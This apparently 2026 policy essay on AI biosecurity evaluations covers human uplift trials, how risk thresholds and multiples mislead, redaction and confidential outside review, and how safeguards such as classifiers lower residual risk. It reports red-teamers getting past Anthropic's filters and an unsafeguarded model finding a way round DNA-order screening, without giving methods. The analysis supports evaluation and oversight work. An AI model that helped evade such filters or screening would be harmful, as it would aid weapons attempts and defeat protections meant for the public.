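Many people took the result as proof that the need for hands-on skill protects the public, since the models knew the biology and the novices still failed. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) tested that interpretation for SecureBio and RAND, a research institute, using the participants' lab notebooks and conversations with the models. It concentrated on the DNA task. Before starting the lab work for this task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and a suitable way to join them, which can be done entirely on a computer.

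According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with models who ordered materials ordered the correct ones. But many of them also ordered wrong pieces and then used those. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 33 used the right pieces in their last attempt, and only 29 of those also used a method that could work. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded. If all 60 had made the right choices and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished this task instead of 12. The estimate of 25 is probably too high, since the people who chose well may also have been better at lab work.

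The models caused some of these failures. Hong and colleagues noticed that they often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended wrong materials. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. This suggests that a repeat of the trial would find more uplift, although beginners would still need to understand the models' advice.

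Growing cells is a better test of hand skills. Biologists traditionally learn from a mentor how to keep cells free of contamination and how to tell by eye whether they are healthy, so the researchers expected the task to be hard. Yet 55% of the people who had only the internet succeeded. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Novices may therefore be able to learn some hand skills without a teacher or a model.

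*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), by SecureBio scientists, argues that biosecurity professionals rely too heavily on inexperience as protection, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The results for growing cells support this argument, but the results for AAV do not, since only 12% of the internet group and 18% of the group with models produced AAV, which Active Site considers simpler to make than influenza.

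### Written tasks with the same generation of models

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices many of the same models but had them work only at a computer. The tasks came from eight sets of biology problems, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and the longest took up to 13 hours. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

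The comparison between the two trials is the best direct evidence for the defense that written tests overstate practical ability. With models of about the same age, novices were roughly four times as accurate on written tests but perhaps 1.4 times as successful at a typical laboratory task. The intervals for these estimates narrowly avoid overlapping, with the written one starting at 2.63 and the laboratory one ending at 2.62. Because the trials differed in their participants and in what counted as success, the gap does not measure exactly how much written tests overstate practical ability. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also concludes that uplift may be much greater in digital work than in physical work.

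The written result has weaknesses of its own. Only ten people, none with a science background, did the multiple-choice and short-answer tasks, taking turns with and without models. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did the long computer tasks, typically one each. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have been less than the novices had. A large multiple can also describe a modest achievement. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, puts the underlying accuracy at 5% without models and 17% with them, so *Novice Uplift?* stresses that the novices still got most answers wrong. (Those rounded figures give a ratio of 3.4, so the 4.16 presumably includes a statistical adjustment.)

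The models often did better alone than novices did with them, so novices would often have scored higher by copying the model's answer than by trying to improve on it. This suggests that the novices didn't get the full benefit of the models, and that people with more practice might get more out of them. The laboratory trial gives less reason to expect practice to help. Forty percent of the people with models never uploaded a picture to ask what was wrong with their experiment, but those who uploaded more pictures or used the models more heavily did no better at growing cells. Over the weeks, people with models came to think less of the models' help, while people without them grew surer that they were missing out.

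### Smaller laboratory trials

Two earlier pilots were too small to be conclusive. In one, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory asked ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab to insert a gene into bacteria and get the bacteria to make a protein. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports that three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If o1 made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favor would occur by chance about 26% of the time. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, which makes o1's effect harder to isolate. After a second attempt, four people with o1 had finished. The paper gives the internet group's total as three, but it counts one success and then one more, which makes two.

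The pilot is more useful for its observations. An earlier version of ChatGPT that could talk and use video kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. o1 did not make that mistake, but its answers were so long that they slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such studies should focus on how a model helps or fails, because people vary too much for small trials to reach statistical significance. The reanalysis of the DNA task supports this view, since the notebooks and conversations were more informative than the success rates.

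Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes the other pilot, in which eight people were asked to follow basic laboratory protocols in 2024. Some had a version of Claude, and the rest had only the internet. Claude made no visible difference, but everyone did surprisingly well. A trial cannot detect uplift when nearly everyone succeeds without a model. Anthropic took the result as a sign that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many people had suggested.

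Britain's AI Security Institute has reported more worrying results. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts with models were almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for recovering a virus as non-experts with only the internet. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that protocols written by models have since proved feasible in a wet lab. Given these findings, developers can no longer argue that the models' written advice sounds good but would not work. The findings do not contradict the 153-person trial, because writing a workable protocol is a different task from carrying it out.

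The Institute also says its internal studies have found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. That is evidence of uplift only if novices without a model do worse. In the 153-person trial, five people completed the core tasks with only the internet.

### Planning trials and the trouble with multiples

Anthropic has also tested how much Claude helps people plan the acquisition of a biological weapon. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes groups of 8 to 10 people who had up to two days to write a plan. One group had only the internet, and the other also had Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a list of key steps.

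In the trial of Claude Opus 4, the internet group scored 25% on average and the group with the model scored 63%, each with an uncertainty of 13 points. According to *Claude 4*, an online summary of the system card, Anthropic calculated an uplift of 2.53 times and had set 2.8 times as the highest acceptable uplift. The scores were too uncertain to distinguish 2.53 from 2.8. Anthropic gave Opus 4 stronger protections as a precaution, without claiming that the model had passed, because it could no longer confidently rule out, based on its tests, that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training.

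Anthropic reached a cautious verdict here, but a limit expressed as a multiple can easily give the wrong result. Suppose a developer decided that a model was dangerous only if it raised scores at least fivefold. The internet group scored 25%, so even if every participant wrote a perfect plan with the model's help, the uplift would be only fourfold, and the developer would conclude that the model was safe. If the internet group had scored 5%, a score of 25% with the model's help would have reached the limit, although most of those plans would probably have been useless.

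The multiple also depends on whether the developer divides scores or odds. Opus 4 raised people's scores from 25% to 63%, an increase of two and a half times, but the odds rose fivefold, from 25:75 to 63:37. A developer can avoid this problem by defining the limit as a result that would worry it, such as a plan without any fatal mistakes. Anthropic already records such mistakes and reports that people with Claude 4 models made substantially fewer of them. For an earlier Claude model, it had said that even the best plan contained errors that would make it fail in practice. That finding is more informative than a multiple, because an attacker needs one plan that works, not a high average score.

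Anthropic cites a 2023 experiment, similar in design to its own trials, that found no significant difference between plans written with models and plans written with the internet alone. It attributes the different result in its own trials to better models. Those trials had small groups, but their results point in the same direction as what Zhang and colleagues found on written tasks.

### Trials with trained biologists

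*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from a model than novices do, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. If so, a trial with novices would underestimate the danger from a biology student. Hong and colleagues found no sign that experience changed the models' effect on how well participants grew cells, but they had deliberately excluded anyone with much experience.

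All the trials with more experienced people have used written tasks. In early 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. The model raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the accuracy of the students' answers by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 nearly doubled the scores of people with PhD-level training on a written task about reconstructing a virus.

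In 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview by giving 33 biologists with doctorates written tasks about virology and catastrophic biological scenarios. Those with models scored 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, a statistically significant difference. None of the plans was fully workable. Scores with models were 1.7 times as high, a smaller multiple than novices had gained from the weaker Opus 4, but the biologists started from a higher score, so the smaller multiple doesn't show that the stronger model helped less.

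As of mid-2026, no controlled trial of trained biologists doing laboratory work appears to have been published. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT in which scientists said AI helped them less in the laboratory than elsewhere. That fits the results for novices. But scientists' impressions of their ordinary work are weak evidence of whether a model could make up for one skill a biologist lacks, which is the kind of help that CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, concerns.

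### What the result means for earlier verdicts

OpenAI had concluded that o3 was below its High threshold, and Google DeepMind had cleared Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models were available in the 153-person trial, and the novices who used them did not clearly do better. This result is consistent with both companies' verdicts. It also makes OpenAI's earlier verdict on o1-preview more believable, since that model was weaker than o3.

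But participants could also use Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had declined to clear. They could switch between models, so the trial cannot show that one company had judged its model more accurately than another had. The results are compatible with both OpenAI's view that o3 was on the cusp of helping novices and Anthropic's view that nobody could rule out such help from Opus 4.

The trial's finding of "no significant difference" is also weaker evidence than it sounds. The trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, so it would miss one 64% of the time, and it would find no significant difference about 95% of the time if models had no effect. A null result is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely if models have no effect as it is if they double the odds, and 3.5 times as likely as it is if they triple them. Someone who was seriously worried about a doubling before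 the trial should be only a little less worried after it.

Even if the verdicts were right, the developers did not know that when they issued them. OpenAI published no laboratory results for o1-preview or o3, and informed forecasters, using the evidence available in 2025, expected models to more than double the success rate.

OpenAI's claim about hands-on skills was also only partly right. Few novices produced AAV, which supports the claim. But more than half of those without a model learned to grow human cells, and almost half of the people with models who ordered DNA made a mistake at a step that requires no manual skill. Such mistakes become less common as models improve, so a verdict that depended on them would not hold for the next good model. A developer that wanted to cite the trial for a 2026 model would first have to show that the model gives beginners no better advice than o3 did.

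### Righetti's proposal for regular trials

Luca Righetti, who had criticized OpenAI's tests of o1-preview, was a senior author on the 153-person trial. Writing for METR, he proposes running such trials about twice a year. He would not require one before every release, because developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out during the 153-person trial. Developers would keep using written tests for each model, and the regular trials would show how far those tests could be trusted.

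A trial with people can cost less than a written test. This one cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, and models surpass most written tests within months. Righetti considers skilled staff scarcer than money, since four people worked on the trial for more than a year. Testing whether models help expert teams design new weapons would be harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define. He wants work on designing such trials to begin now.

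Repeating the trial at the same size could detect a large uplift but might miss a smaller one. Righetti gives an uplift of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would matter. From a baseline of 6.6%, about 75 people in each group would probably be enough to detect it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from the same baseline, researchers would need about 250 in each group by the usual approximation. With fewer people, they could give more weight to intermediate steps, provided they chose in advance which steps would count.

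Righetti also warns that trials may underestimate what models can do, because participants are slow to learn how to use them and outsiders later build tools that make the models more useful. He advises developers to build their safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, because filters take months to develop. His schedule also assumes that a developer can tighten those safeguards after release. A company that has published a model's weights for anyone to download cannot take the model back if a trial six months later shows that the release was a mistake.

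## The defense that the full reasoning would be hazardous to publish

Many objections to developers' verdicts concern missing information. In September 2024, OpenAI published no expert score for its tacit knowledge test. Google did not report how many questions it had asked about bottlenecks, and Anthropic has not said how many experts would have to give Claude the top rating before it changed its verdict. A developer could answer all of these complaints by saying it knows more than it can safely publish.

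This reply appeals to information hazard, the harm that could come from publishing true information. Written out in full, the argument would be:

1. Some of the material behind a verdict would help an attacker.
2. Outsiders cannot judge the verdict without that material.
3. The developer has no safer way to let anyone check it.
4. Therefore outsiders have to take the verdict on trust.

Developers have claimed only that they may need to withhold some details, not that their full reasoning would be hazardous to publish. OpenAI reserves the right to redact its reasoning to protect safety or trade secrets. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic's promise to publish key information about its tests, "not including sensitive details". The suggestion that danger explains particular gaps in system cards comes mainly from outsiders, who were guessing at the companies'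 reasons. Ho and Berg thought that Anthropic might have kept a grading rubric private to avoid revealing what its model could do. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) considered similar motives for other omissions.

### What would help an attacker

Some of the reasoning behind a risk verdict would be hazardous to publish. A rubric for grading weapons plans lists what a good plan contains. An attacker who saw a list of the steps at which a model fails would know where to look for other help and which of the model's answers to distrust. McCaslin and colleagues, who want developers to publish more, accept that some details should stay private, such as how to complete critical parts of an attack or little-known facts about specific pathogens. They add that even a report without instructions can create an "attention hazard"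 by alerting people to a danger they had not considered.

But most of what a reader needs in order to judge a verdict is not of this kind.

| Information | Could it help an attacker? | What a developer could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions and model answers | Yes, if they concern dangerous agents | An example with the sensitive parts removed |
| Rubric for grading a weapons plan | Yes | The range of possible scores and how the graders worked |
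| Steps at which the model fails | Yes | How many steps it failed, and out of how many |
| Prompts used in testing | Sometimes, if they get around refusals | The number of attempts, the computing budget and which safeguards were on |
| Number of experts and their scores | No | The figures |
| Result that would have changed the verdict | No | The figure, and when the developer chose it |

Developers often also leave out details that would be harmless to publish. When Ho and Berg reviewed eight companies' biology testing in June 2025, they acknowledged "genuinely difficult tradeoffs" but doubted that information hazards fully explained the omissions. The system cards often didn't explain how testers had elicited the model's abilities or who had done the red-teaming. Anthropic did not give the range of possible scores in its planning trial, so readers could not tell whether the 125% score implied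 by one of its limits was possible.

The problem was worst for tests other than benchmarks. By Ho and Berg's count, these made up about 60% of Anthropic's biology tests, half of OpenAI's and 20% of Google DeepMind's. For most of these tests, Ho and Berg felt they could do little more than take the companies' word. They pointed out that a company has an incentive to underreport dangerous abilities, since a worse verdict brings extra safety work.

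Haste is a more innocent explanation than self-interest. McCaslin and colleagues note that several teams often contribute to a model report, under intense time pressure and on a commercial schedule. A missing expert score may therefore be an oversight. In either case, the developer could have published the score without helping an attacker.

### The STREAM reporting standard

McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM in 2025 as a checklist of what developers should report about chemical and biological benchmarks. The team, which included people from METR, SecureBio and the research institute GovAI, started from the checklist Righetti had used to criticize OpenAI's tests of o1-preview. The team then revised its drafts with comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

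The standard has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat a test is relevant to, how the testers built and graded it, how they elicited the model's abilities, how the model scored, how people scored, and how the developer interpreted the results. At most 23 criteria apply to any one test because some are alternatives, such as those for human graders and those for automatic ones. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies.

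STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for clearly describing a bad test or a very dangerous model. The standard is meant to give readers enough information to recognize either.

Several criteria concern how a developer gets from a score to a verdict. The developer should explain which scores would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether it chose them before running the test. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence against the ability. A higher score would be weak evidence for it and would lead to more testing. The developer should also report what would have refuted its overall conclusion, how long it had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements about them.

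The standard does not require developers to publish hazardous instructions. While drafting it, the team asked biosecurity experts and people familiar with the companies' testing to flag criteria that might expose sensitive material, and changed or removed those criteria. It is therefore hard to argue that the remaining criteria are generally too dangerous to satisfy, though a particular test may still raise problems that the experts did not foresee.

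STREAM handles such cases in two ways, one of which is to let the developer black out part of an example. In its illustration, a question about modifying a pathogen omits the pathogen's name, the trait and the protocol. Readers can still see that the answer must cover genetic targets, laboratory procedures, safety and a way of checking the result. They can also see that the missing protocol steps run to about 600 words and that the question is about average in difficulty for the test. They learn that the test demands long, detailed planning, which is a different ability from recalling facts.

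If removing the sensitive parts would leave too little, the developer can give the details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute. STREAM does not penalize the omission if the developer confirms in its report that it has done this and the outside body adds a public statement about what it saw. Readers learn almost nothing if that statement only confirms that the body received the rubric. They could interpret the result if the body also said that a score of 60% on the rubric would mean a workable plan.

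### What three model reports left out

In October 2025, Reed and colleagues compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 models and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM standard, choosing these reports because they were among the most detailed. All three came out before the standard existed, so none of the companies had ignored it.

Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, eight were at best partly met, and seven were not met by any. Individual tests met far fewer criteria than the reports did combined. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for its long written questions on biological threats. Anthropic's best-documented test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19.

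These differences are evidence against information hazard as a general explanation. All three companies used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Google DeepMind gave margins of error for its result but no human score, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no margins of error. If the human score was too dangerous for Google DeepMind to publish, the other two should have withheld it as well. Once one company has published a detail about nearly the same test, its competitors can probably publish the same kind of detail safely.

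Reed and colleagues also made the comparison with experts that Google DeepMind had left out. They took expert scores for its six tests from published research and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had beaten the experts on three and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. The comparison favors the model on the virology test, because the experts had taken a harder version. Google DeepMind can't have left out the expert scores to keep them from attackers, since anyone could already look them up.

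OpenAI's virology result shows how much a detail that is harmless to publish, such as a test's format, can matter. On the single-answer version that OpenAI used, o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1, which suggested that o3 was no better at virology. When SecureBio later tested both models under its stricter scoring rule, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI could not have been expected to follow that rule, because SecureBio had not yet published it when OpenAI wrote its report, but OpenAI could have warned readers that the easier format might hide an improvement.

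The case for secrecy is stronger for one of Anthropic's tests, a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons and the steps for making them. Anthropic had good reason not to publish the questions. But its description of the test did not make clear whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure, and a redacted example would have shown which. OpenAI had published such redacted examples in an early 2024 study of GPT-4.

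Reed and colleagues singled out three of the seven criteria that no report met:

- **Example questions.** Danger is a plausible reason to withhold them whole, but not to withhold a redacted one. Developers may also worry that future models will see the questions in training. A single example poses little risk of that.
- **Full details of elicitation.** Some prompts might help an attacker, and others might be commercially valuable. An outside body could check them privately and confirm that the testers had followed good practice.
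- **Results that would have refuted the verdict.** This omission is the most damaging to the defense, because a pass mark contains no biology. OpenAI published its indicative thresholds for GPT-6 Astra in 2026, so it evidently came to consider them safe to disclose.

The comparison has limits. Three reports from one spring cannot represent the industry, and Reed and colleagues thought reporting had generally become more detailed over time. All three researchers had also helped write the standard they were applying, though they sent their assessments to the companies and considered any objections before publishing. They looked only at benchmarks and left out expert red-teaming and trials with people, where more of the evidence may be truly sensitive.

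Given that last point, premise 2 still partly holds. Outsiders can judge a benchmark verdict quite well from scores, baselines and pass marks, but not a verdict such as Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which depended on whether the model's answers would get someone through key bottlenecks. To check that, a reader would have to know the bottlenecks and see the answers. The same is true of Anthropic's finding that experts' plans for novel weapons were not feasible. For such verdicts, the defense depends on premise 3, the claim that no safer channel exists.

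### Confidential review of Anthropic's reasoning

A developer can show its evidence to an outside reviewer who agrees to keep the dangerous parts secret and publishes a conclusion. METR has reviewed Anthropic's evidence this way several times. When it reviewed an earlier risk report (METR, 2025), it saw both the redacted and unredacted drafts and commented on the redactions. Anthropic says that METR and an internal review team both endorsed its estimate of the risk but raised doubts about some of the arguments and evidence.

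METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows in more detail what a reviewer can find. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Opus 4.6 had done too well on most of the company's tests of autonomous work for them to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey asking 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

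METR received the survey questions, details of how Anthropic had followed up on the answers, an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring the pace of research. From an earlier review, it also had five passages that Anthropic had removed from a public document. With this material, it found problems that readers of the public report could not have seen:

- The lowest probability that an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 1% and someone who thought it was 45% would have given the same answer.
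- The survey's title and wording might have nudged employees toward answers that made the model look less capable. One table asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.
- Five employees had at first chosen a higher probability. Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers but did not contact those who had given the reassuring answer. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.
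- One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic had nevertheless written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

METR also objected, as any reader could have, that Anthropic had considered only whether the model could automate research completely. Progress could still become dangerously fast if AI carried out every experiment while people chose the overall direction.

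METR concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate to establish that the risk was very low. It agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on its own tests of the model and the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated an important scientific field. METR (2026) states that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. METR wrote two versions of its review and recommends the original. In the updated version, it dropped its objection to Anthropic's description of the employee who had not answered, because it assumed that Anthropic would correct that description.

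The private material also helped Anthropic. METR said that the company's analysis of how its staff used the model, and examples of the model's mistakes, were meaningful evidence of lower risk. A developer with good evidence that it cannot publish can therefore benefit from a confidential review. But secrecy had also hidden weaknesses in the reasoning, and none of the problems METR found in the survey was an information hazard. Knowing how a question to employees was worded, or that an answer was miscounted, would not help anyone make a weapon or build a more capable model.

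How far readers can trust such a review depends partly on its terms. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but developers give it access to their models and free use of them, which it also uses in its own research. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the whole review, though it redacted nothing. METR hopes to limit such rights to redactions in future. Anthropic had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed a veto.

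The review also took about two months. METR began on March 6 and published on May 8, long after Anthropic had released Opus 4.6. A developer that wanted such a review to affect its release decision would have to start the review earlier or delay the release.

METR's work cannot settle the question for biology, because METR lacked the expertise to review the two sections on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's report and did not review them. Its review of the rest did show that a developer can hand over internal evidence, answer dozens of questions and allow a critical conclusion to be published. Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave METR access to their most capable internal models and shared non-public information about them for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

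### Outside reviewers in biology

A reviewer of biological evidence must know what is dangerous and be trusted to keep it secret. SecureBio writes some of the questions that developers use, so it already holds sensitive material. In the summer of 2026 it published *SecureBio's Principles and Practices for Model Assessment*, which sets out how it handles sensitive findings.

SecureBio withholds information that is hazardous or is protected intellectual property. To decide what is hazardous, it uses BioTIER, a set of biological requests that models should refuse, or consults people from universities, civil society and governments. Developers see its reports before publication and can identify confidential business information for removal, but have no authority to hide poor performance or unfavorable findings. If SecureBio removes anything, it states whether the missing material affects its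 conclusions.

Redaction usually leaves readers unable to tell whether the missing passage contains a minor detail or the main evidence against the verdict. Under that last rule, someone who has read the passage, and who did not write the verdict, tells them which.

SecureBio lets some companies cover the cost of an assessment, but never on terms that depend on the result. It discloses whether it received funding and publishes its own report alongside the developer's. These rules reduce the pressure on SecureBio but don't remove it, because SecureBio still needs developers to grant early access to their next models.

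SecureBio's reports show how much an evaluator can safely publish. For GPT-5.5, SecureBio disclosed that it had access to two early versions from April 2 to April 9, 2026, that OpenAI had turned off the biological filters, and that the model had beaten every human expert score on its knowledge tests. It also reported that a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards had found a way to evade some of the systems that sellers of made-to-order DNA use to screen orders for dangerous sequences, though SecureBio thought the method would be inconvenient for an attacker to use. This finding sounds much more sensitive, but SecureBio told the public that the method existed and how serious it was without publishing the method.

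SecureBio's tests can show that a model is highly capable, but not whether OpenAI drew the right conclusion from its own experts' judgments. To check that, a biologist would need to do what METR did with the employee survey. SecureBio has also written a report on one of Anthropic's risk reports, and the outside reviewers of Claude Mythos 5.1 cited SecureBio's report as an example of the independent assessment they wanted.

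Anthropic's policy does not clearly require it to seek such an assessment for each new model. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company promises only to "work towards a practice of" seeking public outside review of its periodic risk reports. Premise 3 is false as a general claim because a safer channel exists. A developer could still argue that no suitable reviewer was available before a particular release, but it would have to make that case for each release.

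### Public danger and trade secrets

Developers also keep information secret to protect their business. Anthropic said on the cover of its May 2025 safeguards report that it had redacted proprietary information and unfinished analyses, as well as information that could help attackers. All three can be legitimate reasons for redaction, but only the risk of helping attackers supports the defense that publication would be hazardous.

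Safety and commercial motives are harder to separate when the withheld information concerns AI research itself. In a November 2026 assessment of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. Anthropic could defend this as a safety measure, because faster progress elsewhere might leave less time to make AI safe. The redactions also protect its lead over competitors. Readers cannot tell how much each motive contributed, and Anthropic may not know either.

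METR still published its own estimate that the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. This gave readers a conclusion from a reviewer who had seen the evidence but had not written Anthropic's account of it. An outside reviewer is just as useful when the secrecy is for commercial reasons, since the reviewer can be bound to confidentiality in either case.

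California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows developers to remove information from the documents they must publish if the purpose is to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information they removed and justify the removal, as far as they can without revealing what they are trying to protect. They must also keep the unredacted information for five years. The final text of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, closely follows California's law and appears to include the same permission and duty to explain.

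The duty to give reasons should help readers tell whether a developer withheld a dangerous protocol or a trade secret. But it applies to material that a developer removes from a document, and most of the harmless details missing from system cards were probably never in the document. A developer that summarizes a test without mentioning the expert baseline has not redacted the baseline, so it does not seem to have to explain the omission. Neither law appears to require a developer to show the complete version to an independent reviewer before releasing the model.

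## The defense that safeguards lower the remaining risk

A developer that cannot show its model to be harmless can still argue that hardly anyone will manage to misuse it. Written out, the argument is:

1. The model may be able to help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.
2. Safeguards stop nearly everyone who would use it for that.
3. The risk that remains is small enough to accept.
4. Therefore the developer may release the model.

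The fact that safeguards lower the remaining risk can be a good argument for releasing a model. But it doesn't establish that the model is below a capability threshold, which is what OpenAI claimed about o3.

### Ability and access

A model can have a dangerous ability even when safeguards stop people from misusing it, so evidence that the safeguards work doesn't show that the ability is missing. OpenAI put substantial protections on o3, but it could not have cited them to show that o3 was below High, because High describes what people could do with the model's help if nothing stopped them.

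OpenAI's older framework made the two claims easy to confuse because it allowed the release only of models rated Medium or lower after safeguards. A released model could therefore be rated Medium because it was weak or because safeguards had lowered its rating.

Anthropic has separated the claims more carefully. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) treats the model as having crossed CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, and argues separately that its protections make the remaining risk "low but still not negligible". To explain why the model is below CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, it cites the model's weaknesses and does not mention filters. But someone who reads only that the risk is low can't tell whether Anthropic is attributing this to the model's weaknesses or to the safeguards.

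### A formula for residual risk

A simple formula shows how ability and safeguards combine:

Residual risk = attempts × share that get past the safeguards × chance of success with the model's help × harm from each success

Better safeguards reduce the share of attempts that get past them. A more capable model raises the chance of success. All the numbers in the table are invented, and they assume that each success causes 1,000 deaths.

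| | Attempts a year | Share that get past | Chance of success | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, no safeguards | 200 | 100% | 0.1% | 200 |
| Older model, filters | 200 | 5% | 0.1% | 10 |
| Newer model, same filters | 200 | 5% | 2% | 200 |
| Newer model, better filters | 200 | 0.25% | 2% | 10 |

Filters that block 95% of attempts cut the risk to a twentieth. If the next model makes attempts 20 times as likely to succeed, the risk with the same filters rises to what it was for the first model without filters. To get back to ten expected deaths, the developer would have to block 99.75% of attempts. Risk can therefore rise even if the blocking rate stays the same, so a developer needs a rough estimate of its model's ability to work out how good the filters have to be.

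The formula leaves out several complications. Some attackers would succeed without the model, so the risk the model adds is smaller than the total. Better models may also attract more attempts. The people who get past the safeguards are probably more skilled than the average attacker. If they are five times as likely to succeed as the average, the risk is five times what the formula gives.

Developers rarely have numbers to put into such a formula. In its May 2025 report on the safeguards for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic wrote that nobody could yet quantify the risk using solid real-world statistics. It instead adopted a qualitative standard that required it to identify how AI was most likely to help people obtain such weapons and to put "significant obstacles" in their way.

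### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic wrote that report because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 was over the threshold for known weapons. Its rules required the same protections in that case as for a model found to be over the threshold, so it activated a package it calls AI Safety Level 3. It released the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time without those protections.

The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, smaller AI models that filter questions and answers as they appear. Slower monitors look for misuse afterward. Anthropic also pays outsiders up to $26,000 for reporting a serious weakness, hires companies to watch for stolen credentials, and expects to repair many weaknesses within one to ten days.

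Anthropic invited people to try to get past an earlier set of filters. Of those who tried, 339 obtained an answer to the first of eight questions, but only four obtained answers to all eight, usually with less detail than the unprotected model would have given. The result supports Anthropic's claim that the filters are a serious obstacle. But four in 339 is not the share in the formula, since real attackers may be more persistent than volunteers or need answers to easier questions. Anthropic also warned that the filters it deployed might be less robust, because they were smaller and it had tuned them to block fewer harmless requests.

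The case for the filters also depends on how much help an attacker needs. Anthropic expected a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and provisionally set aside threats that involve only a short exchange. If each question had an independent 20% chance of getting past the filters, someone who needed five answers would get all of them only about 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵). Needing more answers makes no difference if one method gets every question past the filters, which is why Anthropic concentrated on preventing such methods.

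Anthropic kept this assumption in its August 2026 risk report. Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi, 2026) agreed in *Anthropic Risk Report* that long use is probably riskier, but objected that an attacker may be stuck at a single step, which one exchange could solve. Anthropic conceded in its safeguards report that its protection is weaker where a little guidance is enough. It considered such threats less likely, but said it was unsure of that judgment.

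### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5

OpenAI treated GPT-6 Astra as High in biology after the model passed three of its four written tests, but acknowledged that laboratory studies with people might change this conclusion. Adding protections before such a study is sensible because OpenAI can remove them if the study finds that the model doesn't help novices, whereas waiting for the results could leave a dangerous model unprotected for months.

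The 153-person trial, though, would probably have missed a doubling of the odds of success, so another result of "no significant difference" from a trial of that size would be a weak reason to lower the protections.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol against attempts to get past its refusals. OpenAI also trained Astra to be more cautious with users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. These are improvements over an earlier model, and they don't show what share of attempts still succeed. If Astra is also better at biology than its predecessor, the remaining risk could have risen or fallen.

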